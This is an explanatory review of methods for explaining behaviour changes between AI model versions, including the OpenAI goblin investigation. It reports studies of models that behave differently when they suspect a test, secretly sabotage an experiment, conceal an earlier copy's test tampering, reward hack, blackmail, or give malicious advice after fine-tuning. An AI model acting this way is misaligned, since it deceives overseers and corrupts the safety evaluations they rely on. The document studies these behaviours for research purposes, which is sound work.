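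Human investigators and AI tools that analyse behaviour can make the same mistakes, so *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations by their predictions about edits to the input. One claim was that a model's false description of a function depended on the parameter names "max" and "min". The claim held up when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Every false claim had seemed promising enough for an investigator to test.

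### Does awareness of a test change behaviour?

The cues in the invented example matter only if models recognise tests and act on that recognition. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, writing this in the reasoning and acting on it. Most studies can observe only whether a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested.

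The simplest approach is to compare runs whose reasoning mentions a possible test with runs whose reasoning doesn't. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that extends from chat to robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes that mentioned a test and 39% of the others. Results elsewhere differ. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a scenario where an AI agent objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs that mentioned a test and 4 of the 8 that didn't. Kimi K2.5's whistleblowing rate was nearly the same either way.

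These comparisons are observational, because the researchers didn't decide which runs would mention a test. An obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, even if suspicion has no effect on safety. In *SayDo*, reasoning mentioned a test in 19% of single-turn episodes but 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot over many steps. If unsafe behaviour also differs between the two kinds of episode, that could account for part of the gap in unsafe behaviour between runs that mention a test and runs that don't.

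Adding a cue to the prompt is a proper experiment. Betley and colleagues began the giraffe question and similar ones with a note telling the model it was being evaluated, and bias fell on average. The note may have worked by making the model suspect a test or by reminding it to be careful.

Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning itself, for example by writing its beginning, with or without a remark about being tested, and letting the model continue. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks rules or hides information. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports their finding that inserting or removing such remarks changed the rate of covert actions. Schoen and colleagues concluded that awareness of a test makes these actions less common.

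Later results are mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that evaluation awareness had only a limited effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that awareness raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. The studies used different models and measured different behaviours, so they don't necessarily contradict one another.

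The content of the suspicion may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated remarks that the user was testing the model's ability from remarks about testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning contained a remark about ability testing. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of suspicion could find no average effect even if each kind has a strong effect.

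This matters for comparisons between versions because newer models seem to mention tests more often. Bharadwaj describes two versions of the open model OLMo that differ only in that one received additional reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that this extra training roughly doubled how often the model made such remarks. If the remarks reflect a growing tendency to behave well when tested, part of the newer version's safety score would depend on cues, as in the invented example. The doubling alone doesn't establish this, so a researcher would also need to run both versions with and without the cues.

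Removing the remarks doesn't necessarily remove the awareness. Aditya and Gerson found a similar limitation when they studied concealment in DeepSeek R1. In their scenario, the model discovered that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with a test, and it concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 33.0% when they repeatedly regenerated any reasoning that mentioned the earlier copy's identity, but the model could still read about the earlier copy in its prompt. The rate fell to 7.4% when they instead changed the prompt so that a human whistleblower had done the tampering.

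Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested the limitation in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then regenerated its reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tasks that looked like tests, and for a second model the gap was 65.3 points. An experiment that edits only the reasoning can therefore find little effect even when awareness of the test strongly influences behaviour, so some researchers try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested instead.

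## Experiments inside the model

Suppressing a model's representation of being tested means changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the values in it. Anyone with access to the weights can record the activations, compare them between two checkpoints, and overwrite them to see whether the behaviour changes.

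### Finding what differs between two checkpoints

Ciaperoni and colleagues demonstrate several ways to compare checkpoints on a small model, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters). After they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, it tended to play down symptoms and discourage people from seeking timely care.

One tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The researchers trained a probe on activations from a single layer to tell the original model's responses from the fine-tuned model's, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

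Another is a similarity score for whole layers. Both models process the same prompts, which gives two tables of activations, X and Y, with one row per prompt and each column centred on zero. Linear CKA, a common score, is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two layers arrange the prompts in the same pattern and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. In the medical experiment, the early layers stayed similar, the last three diverged, and the third from last (layer 22 of 24) diverged most. Rewording the prompts or repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds gave almost the same profile across layers.

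A sparse autoencoder describes a difference in more readable terms. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Of the 20 features that changed most in the medical model, eight became less active. None of them was among the 20 most active features in the fine-tuned model, so anyone who examined only that model would probably have missed them.

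All of these results are correlations. Fine-tuning changes tone, length and vocabulary along with the advice, and each of these changes alters the activations whether or not it affects the behaviour being studied. A difference in a late layer can also result from the changed behaviour, because activations there already reflect the different words the two models are about to produce. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it.

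Feature names can also be misleading. Fine-tuning weakened a feature that the researchers had labelled as acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures, but strengthened one labelled as poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies. These opposite changes are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the model stopped noticing emergencies.

### Patching, steering and mediation

To test whether an internal difference matters, researchers change it and measure the behaviour again. In activation patching, they replace part of one run's activations with those from another run or another model. In steering, they push the activations along a chosen direction:

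h′ = h + αw

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, w is the direction, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α suppresses whatever the direction represents.

Patching gives a measure of mediation, the part of an effect that passes through a particular component. Let Y(v, m) be the rate of some behaviour when the model is version v but the component's state is m. The change between an old and a new version then splits into two parts:

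Y(new, m_new) − Y(old, m_old) = [Y(old, m_new) − Y(old, m_old)] + [Y(new, m_new) − Y(old, m_new)]

The first bracket is the indirect effect, the change in Y when the old model receives only the component's new state. The second is the direct effect of everything else. Both contain the counterfactual Y(old, m_new), which researchers can measure by running the old model with the patch.

### How much of the change one layer carried

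Ciaperoni and colleagues measured how often each model recommended urgent care in response to 93 prompts that described urgent situations. They counted a reply as a recommendation if it contained any phrase from a list. As a placebo control, they fine-tuned another copy of the original model in the same way but on correct medical advice.

| Model | Urgent-care rate | Change from original (points) | 95% interval |
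|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | | |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Fine-tuned on good advice | 36.6% | +7.5 | −4.3 to 18.3 |

Medical fine-tuning in general did not lower the rate. The model trained on bad advice had a rate 25.8 points below the placebo's (interval 14.0 to 37.6), and the two models differed only in the quality of the advice in their training data.

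The researchers then patched layer 22. As the fine-tuned model wrote each reply, they replaced its state at that layer with the original model's. They also did the reverse, which gives all four combinations:

| Model | Layer 22 from the original | Layer 22 from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 22.6% | 10.8% |

The patch restored 11.8 of the 18.3 points, or about 65% of the drop. The reverse patch removed 18.3 points from the original model, the entire drop. Layer 22 therefore accounts for about 65% or 100% of the drop, depending on which model receives the patch. The decompositions of misconduct rates depended on order in the same way.

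The gap between the two shares may be noise, because it is six prompts out of 93. The interval for the 11.8 points is 2.2 to 20.4, so even if the 18.3-point drop were exact, the share restored could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. The patched rate stayed between 22.6% and 23.7% across three fine-tuning seeds, but all three used the same prompts.

The share also depends on the outcome measure. When another language model rated the safety of the replies from 1 to 5, the average fell from 3.57 to 1.97 after fine-tuning and rose to 3.73 with the patch. By that measure, the patch restored slightly more than the full drop.

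Two controls show that the recovery was not just a side effect of disturbing the model. Patching the third layer instead produced no recovery, with an urgent-care rate of 7.5%. Patching layer 22 of the placebo model lowered its rate from 36.6% to 28.0%. This drop was not statistically significant, but it is about what we would expect if the patch moves any model towards the original model's rate of 29.0%.

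Each layer adds to the state it receives, so the state at layer 22 also contains what earlier layers contributed. Replacing that state gives the fine-tuned model the result of most of the original model's computation, with only two layers left to alter it. A large recovery is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the model mainly at layer 22. Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which patching the final layer trivially reproduces the original model's output. The failure of the patch at layer 3 is the most informative result, because it suggests that most of the change arises somewhere between layers 3 and 22. Patching the layers in between, one at a time, would narrow this down.

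The location also varies between models. When the researchers repeated the analysis on three larger models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, CKA was lowest at the last layer of each, where a patch is uninformative. An adjusted version of the score pointed to layer 13 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Patching the chosen layers brought the safety ratings of all three models close to their original levels.

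### Requirements for explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate ten requirements for explaining a behavioural change, in four groups:

- **Comparability.** The analyst measures both versions in the same way, locates the difference in a specific part of the model, and sets aside differences that also appear when the behaviour stays the same.
- **Validity.** The explanation holds up under reworded prompts and different seeds, and a placebo shows that it is specific to the change in question.
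- **Actionability.** An intervention can confirm or refute the explanation, and the explanation identifies something a developer can adjust.
- **Monitoring.** Saved checkpoints show when the difference arose, every claim has a traceable source, and the report separates correlations from tested causes.

The placebo requirement matters most here, because even a successful patch doesn't show whether the suspected ingredient or fine-tuning in general caused the internal difference. The researchers' experiment doesn't meet every requirement, because they did not examine checkpoints from during fine-tuning. They therefore can't tell whether the difference at layer 22 appeared before the advice got worse, or whether it appeared gradually or suddenly.

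Their analysis also does not settle how much of a behaviour an explanation must cover. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an account of a model's internals is complete. It suggests a measure like R² in regression for the share of the behaviour that the proposed components explain. The 65% and 100% above are rough versions of such a measure, and they show that researchers would have to agree on the direction of the patch.

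### Persona features in emergent misalignment

In a much larger OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a narrow field, such as car maintenance or health, or on insecure code. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct answers did not.

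To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then narrowed these down:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the 10 that most increased misaligned answers, while limiting incoherent answers to 10%.
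3. They read the texts that activated each of the 10 most strongly, to find out what the features represented.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering away from it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters during pretraining and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. On this account, the misconduct spreads because these characters also behave badly in other ways.

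Steering the original model provides weaker evidence than suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned models. Adding a villain's voice to almost any model would probably make it sound like a villain, even if fine-tuning caused misalignment in some other way. Suppression comes closer to testing mediation, but as with Anthropic's stories about good AI systems, a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The feature's activity also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, which strengthens the case. However, the researchers chose the feature partly for its average rise in nine of those misaligned models, so this perfect separation is weaker evidence than it appears.

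Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of misconduct, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase them.

The feature's activity also gave an early warning of misalignment, rising substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to reward hack. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

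An auditor would usually face a harder task. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew which behaviour to look for, that it was easy to elicit and grade, and that the fine-tuning was brief. They repeated the first step using only the training examples, without the prompts that elicit misconduct, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. An auditor reading that list might well notice them. But the second step, which showed that the features affect misconduct, still required a test for misconduct.

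### Suppressing the representation of being tested

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and Anthropic uses steering to address this problem. Researchers can find a direction for test awareness by averaging the model's activations on material that suggests a test and subtracting the average for similar material that doesn't. They then suppress that direction and repeat the safety tests.

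In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's results for that model, in which suppression led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misconduct, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, suppression again increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* gives a similar account.

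Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a misuse attempt, in which case the same suspicion would help it resist misuse in real use. thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the representation is also active when real users attempt misuse. If it is, suppressing it removes a safeguard that also works outside tests, and the original test scores are a better guide to real behaviour than the scores under suppression.

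The experiment also assumes that suppression reduces the model's awareness and changes little else. thezvi reports that suppression reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but, at least under some conditions, had little effect on awareness that the model did not express. For Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, across six steering conditions, more awareness generally went with more misconduct. If suppression caused misconduct by lowering awareness, we would expect the opposite pattern. Six conditions are too few to settle whether awareness is the mediator, but they make it less certain. Equally strong edits in unrelated directions could serve as a placebo control to show how much misconduct comes from disturbing the model at all.

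To find out whether a newer version scores better because of test awareness, a developer would have to suppress that awareness in both versions, as with the cues in the previous section's invented example.

### Better answers in the wrong language

An internal edit can improve a score for a reason its designers did not intend. Zhao and colleagues proposed that language-specific activity in a model's middle layers interferes with its reasoning, and that suppressing it should help the model solve maths problems in many languages. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 variants of this edit on a Qwen 2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters, using 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. It checked whether the answer was correct and whether the reply was in the language of the question.

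| Setting | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Edit with the most correct answers | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Edit with the best combined score | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit that looked best by accuracy made the model switch languages in about a fifth of its replies and lowered the combined score by almost nine points. The edit in the last row raised the combined score by 1.6 points. The researchers chose that edit from 37 candidates using the same problems they scored it on, so they say the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

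They also produced similar accuracy gains without editing the activations. They left each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer into English or Chinese. Over nine other languages, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with English and 3.4 with Chinese, while the share of replies in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points respectively. The edit may therefore have worked by moving the model towards a language in which it is better at maths. The similar gains don't prove this, because two interventions can have the same effect through different mechanisms, and the prompts caused far more switching than the edit did. But an analyst who saw only the accuracy could easily have taken the gain as evidence that language interferes with reasoning.

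The edit didn't remove the information it targeted, either. In three of the four models the researchers probed, a probe trained before the edit identified the language only 24% to 36% of the time afterwards. A new probe, trained on the edited activations, was right more than 99.7% of the time. Similarly, if an existing probe no longer detects test awareness after suppression, the model may still have the information.

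### Several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour

Explanations of a model's internals usually claim more than a patch shows, namely that a certain part of the model carries out a certain step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the evidence can single out one such explanation. This is the identification problem again, applied to mechanisms instead of causal effects. The researchers studied a network small enough to check every possible explanation of it.

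The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". An explanation should include which method the network uses and where each step happens.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started with two candidate methods and looked for neurons that responded to patches exactly as each step of the method should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Patching therefore gave perfect results for explanations that contradicted one another.

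The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who claims the problem disappears at scale would have to show why.

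This ambiguity doesn't undermine the basic result of the medical experiment. For a given set of prompts, replacing the state at layer 22 has a well-defined effect, which the researchers measured by running the model. The ambiguity affects further claims about what that state means, such as the suggestion that fine-tuning suppressed concepts related to acute symptoms.

Redundancy can also make a patch misleading. Suppose either of two components is enough to make a model give bad advice. Replacing only one with its old state changes nothing, because the other still produces the bad advice. Each component appears to carry none of the change, but replacing both would reverse all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks. It recommends more varied and targeted interventions, such as patching components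 in combination.

A single component's effect may differ between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of every connection in a small version of GPT-2 and found that the effects varied widely between similar inputs. Small changes to the data or the settings produced very different circuits. They recommend repeating the whole analysis on resampled prompts and reporting how much the result changes.

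### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result in which a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Other researchers have found seemingly meaningful sparse autoencoder features in random networks.

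The paper's remedy, which doesn't require retraining, is to run the same analysis on randomised networks and see whether the real network gives a stronger result. If it gives a stronger result than each of 20 randomised networks, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

A random network is too easy a comparison for a change between two versions of a model, because both versions have learned a great deal. A placebo-trained model is more suitable, as are two copies that differ only in their seeds. The choice of comparison matters most in large searches. If an analyst tested 2.1 million unchanged features at the 5% level, about 105,000 would appear to have changed. Wang and colleagues avoided relying on such tests by steering the model with 1,000 candidate features, but they kept only the 10 strongest, so the measured effects of those 10 may be somewhat too large.

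### Edits that put a model in an unnatural state

A patched or steered model can be in a state that no prompt would produce, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally operates. Garbled replies can be a sign of this. When Ciaperoni and colleagues patched the layer with the lowest similarity score in a 4-billion-parameter model, several replies were garbled, so they used another layer. Wang and colleagues limited incoherent answers to 10% for the same reason. These precautions catch only visible damage, because a model in an unnatural state can still reply fluently.

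Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a few directions can activate a "dormant" pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The patch then changes the behaviour, which can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model ordinarily works this way. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that the two sides want different things from an explanation. The reply is reasonable if the goal is to stop a model from giving bad advice, but a pathway that an update never used can't explain why the update changed the advice.

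Patching between versions also requires that a given pattern of activations mean roughly the same thing in both. This is plausible after brief fine-tuning, but two models trained separately from scratch can arrange the same information quite differently, so moving activations directly from one to the other would produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues expect that longer post-training may also require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for two models.

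### From the mechanism back to the training

Layer 22 mediated much of the drop in urgent-care advice, but the patch doesn't show that training on bad medical advice caused the drop. The patch would have had the same effect after any other training that left the model in the same state. We know the cause here because the researchers chose the training data and compared the result with a placebo.

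They also tried to trace the behaviour to particular training examples. For one dangerous reply, they calculated how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely, then looked for the examples that had pushed the weights in the most similar direction. The closest match described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack, and its answer attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain and advised waiting. Most of the other top ten matches also advised delaying care. This is a good way to find examples that may have caused the behaviour, but confirming that they did would require an ablation.

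Wang and colleagues also reduced misalignment with training data unrelated to its cause. After they briefly trained the model that insecure code had misaligned on correct health advice, its misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. Their theory that the toxic persona comes from pretraining is plausible, since the feature responds to toxic characters in ordinary text. Testing it would require a model whose pretraining data lacked such characters.

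### Are behavioural experiments enough?

Some researchers doubt that explaining a change requires experiments inside the model. A developer can detect the change, try different training data and keep whatever works, as Anthropic did to address blackmail by its models. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that evaluation only describes what changed. In their view, a developer without an internal explanation cannot anticipate the next change or design a targeted fix, and a model that passes its tests may fail after a minor update.

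That reply is fair for a comparison of two scores, but it leaves out behavioural experiments. The strongest evidence in their own study that bad advice caused the drop is the comparison with the placebo model, which requires no access to activations. In another experiment that used only prompts and replies, they added the phrase "but it's probably something serious" to the 93 urgent prompts and tested three versions of Llama 3.1. The phrase raised the original model's urgent-care rate but had almost no effect after fine-tuning on bad advice. It also had no significant effect on a placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing. Without the placebo, they would have attributed the lost sensitivity to the medical data. The evidence that fine-tuning in general reduces sensitivity to the phrase is still weak. The interval for the phrase's effect was 2 to 17 points in the original model and −4 to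 13 in the placebo, so the two may not differ at all.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a better reason to look inside the model. Many different processes can produce the same outputs on any finite set of prompts, but their outputs may differ on prompts that nobody has tried. A model that is honest and one that is honest only when it suspects a test can get the same score. Internal measurements can sometimes distinguish them, although they also leave several explanations open. They can't replace behavioural tests, since every patching and steering experiment in this section needed a behavioural outcome. In the multilingual study, a second outcome, the language of the reply, revealed the problem with the edit.

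Much of the disagreement is about whether internal measurements improve predictions of behaviour in untested situations more than the same effort spent on further behavioural testing would. The rise of the toxic persona at 5% bad data is encouraging because it came before any misconduct on the standard test. But the misconduct appeared in other models, trained on larger shares of bad data, and the researchers already knew which feature to watch. A stronger test would have two groups forecast how a new version will behave in unfamiliar scenarios, one using only behavioural results and the other also using internal measurements.

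## Investigations of changes in deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far began with a suspected cause. When a released model starts behaving oddly, the developer has to work backwards from the behaviour to one of many possible causes. Developers can search usage logs and training records that outsiders can't see, but even they rarely have a suitable comparison model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search in detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used to train one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

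### Counting the goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The words had clearly become more common, but we can't tell from the percentages how common they were. A word that goes from 4 to 11 uses per 100,000 replies has risen by 175% but is still rare. A change in the model may not have caused the rise, since users might have been asking more about fantasy games, or the replies might have become longer. Longer replies alone would have raised both words by about the same proportion, so they can't be the whole explanation. The rise could have come from a different mix of conversations or from higher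 rates within each kind of conversation, which a Kitagawa decomposition would separate, but OpenAI published no such breakdown for November. Running the same sample of requests through GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would also have separated the two.

Another problem is that the researcher proposed these two words because they had already stood out. Any update will make some of the thousands of rare words much more common. We would need to know how much the use of other rare words changed to judge whether 175% is remarkable. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

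### Users who chose the Nerdy personality

A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern in who was getting the goblins. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which gave the model an extra system prompt. The one called Nerdy told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension with its language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate of mentions was therefore

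(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with the personality as without it.

OpenAI reasonably argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the 78-fold difference could still reflect the users rather than the personality, because users chose the personality themselves, and those who want a nerdy assistant may also be more likely to talk about fantasy games.

Suppose the personality had no effect, and goblins came up more often in Nerdy responses only because more of those responses were in fantasy conversations. The ratio between the two mention rates then couldn't exceed the ratio between the shares of responses that were in fantasy conversations. A ratio of 78 would require that share to be at least 78 times as large for Nerdy responses as for others. If fantasy conversations made up 1% of other responses, they would have to make up at least 78% of Nerdy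 ones. That is hard to believe, so the users' interests could account for part of the gap but probably not most of it.

This leaves the prompt and the training. A prompt that asks for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins a few times, and OpenAI says the prompt partly explains the quirk. But it doesn't explain why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, unless the prompt also changed or more people chose it.

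### A reward that favoured creature words

Because of that rise, OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

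Since both groups of outputs came from the same tasks, the users' interests can't explain this result. Chance is harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If a coin toss decided the direction in each dataset, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creature words about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had checked 20 independent rewards, at least one would have shown a result this extreme by chance nearly a quarter of the time. However, the breakdown by personality had pointed to Nerdy before the audit identified its reward, so a coincidence seems unlikely.

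Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward, which was meant to encourage playfulness, may have responded to those other features rather than to the words themselves. OpenAI could test this by replacing each goblin with a plainer noun and scoring the response again. Reinforcement learning would strengthen the goblins either way, so the result matters less for explaining the habit than for a developer who wants to remove the goblins and keep the playfulness.

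Even a slight advantage can compound over many rounds of training. Suppose a word appears in one response in 1,000, and each round multiplies its odds by 1.05. After 100 rounds, it will appear in about 12% of responses. The audit therefore identified a reward that could have caused the habit, but it did not measure how much of the habit that reward caused.

### Goblins without the personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions occurred without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI cautiously concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

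That is a reasonable reading, but a separate cause that acted in both conditions would have produced the same pattern. Another reward might have favoured creature words, although the audit makes this less likely, or the training data might have contained more of them.

The parallel rise is an example of interference between the treated and untreated parts of one training run. An analyst who used the responses without the prompt as a control group and compared the proportional increases would have concluded that the reward had almost no effect.

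A direct test would start from the same checkpoint and repeat the training with only this reward removed. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Comparing the final model with an earlier checkpoint from the same run would not isolate the reward's effect, because the earlier checkpoint also lacks all the other training in between.

OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's outputs, and the company reuses some of those outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses. The model then becomes more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", as the loop would require. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these examples came from models trained with the Nerdy reward, or how many would normally appear in data of this kind. Its investigation also identified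 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

If the loop is real, it complicates the direct test. Suppose OpenAI retrained GPT-5.5 without the reward but kept the same fine-tuning data. Any goblins from earlier models would still be in that data, so removing the reward might make little difference even if it had started the whole habit. To measure the reward's total effect, OpenAI would also have to retrain the earlier models without it and rebuild the fine-tuning data from their outputs.

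### The goblins fall and rise again

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. This drop is better evidence about the prompt's effect than the original breakdown by personality, because people who had used Nerdy presumably went on discussing the same subjects. If their interests had caused the goblin mentions, the mentions would have continued under another personality.

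If former Nerdy users had started getting goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else after OpenAI retired the personality, total mentions would have dropped by about 66%, based on the published shares. A smaller drop would suggest that part of the gap between the two groups came from the users, but OpenAI's written account gives no percentage. Retiring a personality changes only the instructions, so the fall is evidence about the prompt's effect on GPT-5.4, but not about the reward.

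GPT-5.5 then mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality, so the prompt was not necessary for the habit. OpenAI explains that it began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause. This fits the reward explanation, but also almost any other cause in the training that OpenAI had not yet removed.

The company has since removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. If a later model mentions fewer goblins, that won't show which change was responsible. The filter could also work whatever the original cause was, as with Anthropic's remedies for blackmail. Four otherwise identical training runs, perhaps on a small model, would separate the two changes:

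| | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| **With the reward** | Reproduces the original conditions | Shows whether the reward can create the habit without the examples |
| **Without the reward** | Shows whether the examples can sustain the habit without the reward | Shows how much of the habit has some other cause |

On the published evidence, the Nerdy reward is a likely cause of the rise in goblin mentions. It favoured words like "goblin", OpenAI used it to train the personality in which they were most common, and mentions increased during training. It is still unknown how much of the rise the reward explains, especially the original 175%, because OpenAI does not report how common goblin mentions were under Nerdy at that time.

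### What outsiders could see

OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. People on Twitter were soon experimenting with the model and guessing at the cause of these mentions. LM Arena, a platform where users compare models, confirmed the phenomenon by plotting how often GPT models used words such as "goblin" and "troll" in its own traffic, where it had not instructed them to avoid such words.

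*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of the guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few human raters liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their preference. Someone else thought the model had picked up the habit from programming, where engineers call baffling behaviour "cursed".

The post also describes a quick experiment on five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, that ran each prompt about ten times through OpenAI's API, with and without the Codex system prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten when asked for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure drew almost no mentions of goblins from any model.

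The author took this as evidence against a training artefact, because one should have shown up in these tests. The author leaned slightly towards the idea that coding personas sometimes bring out the goblins, but called the study "surface-level". A later comment on the post linked to OpenAI's explanation and said that Alexander had been right.

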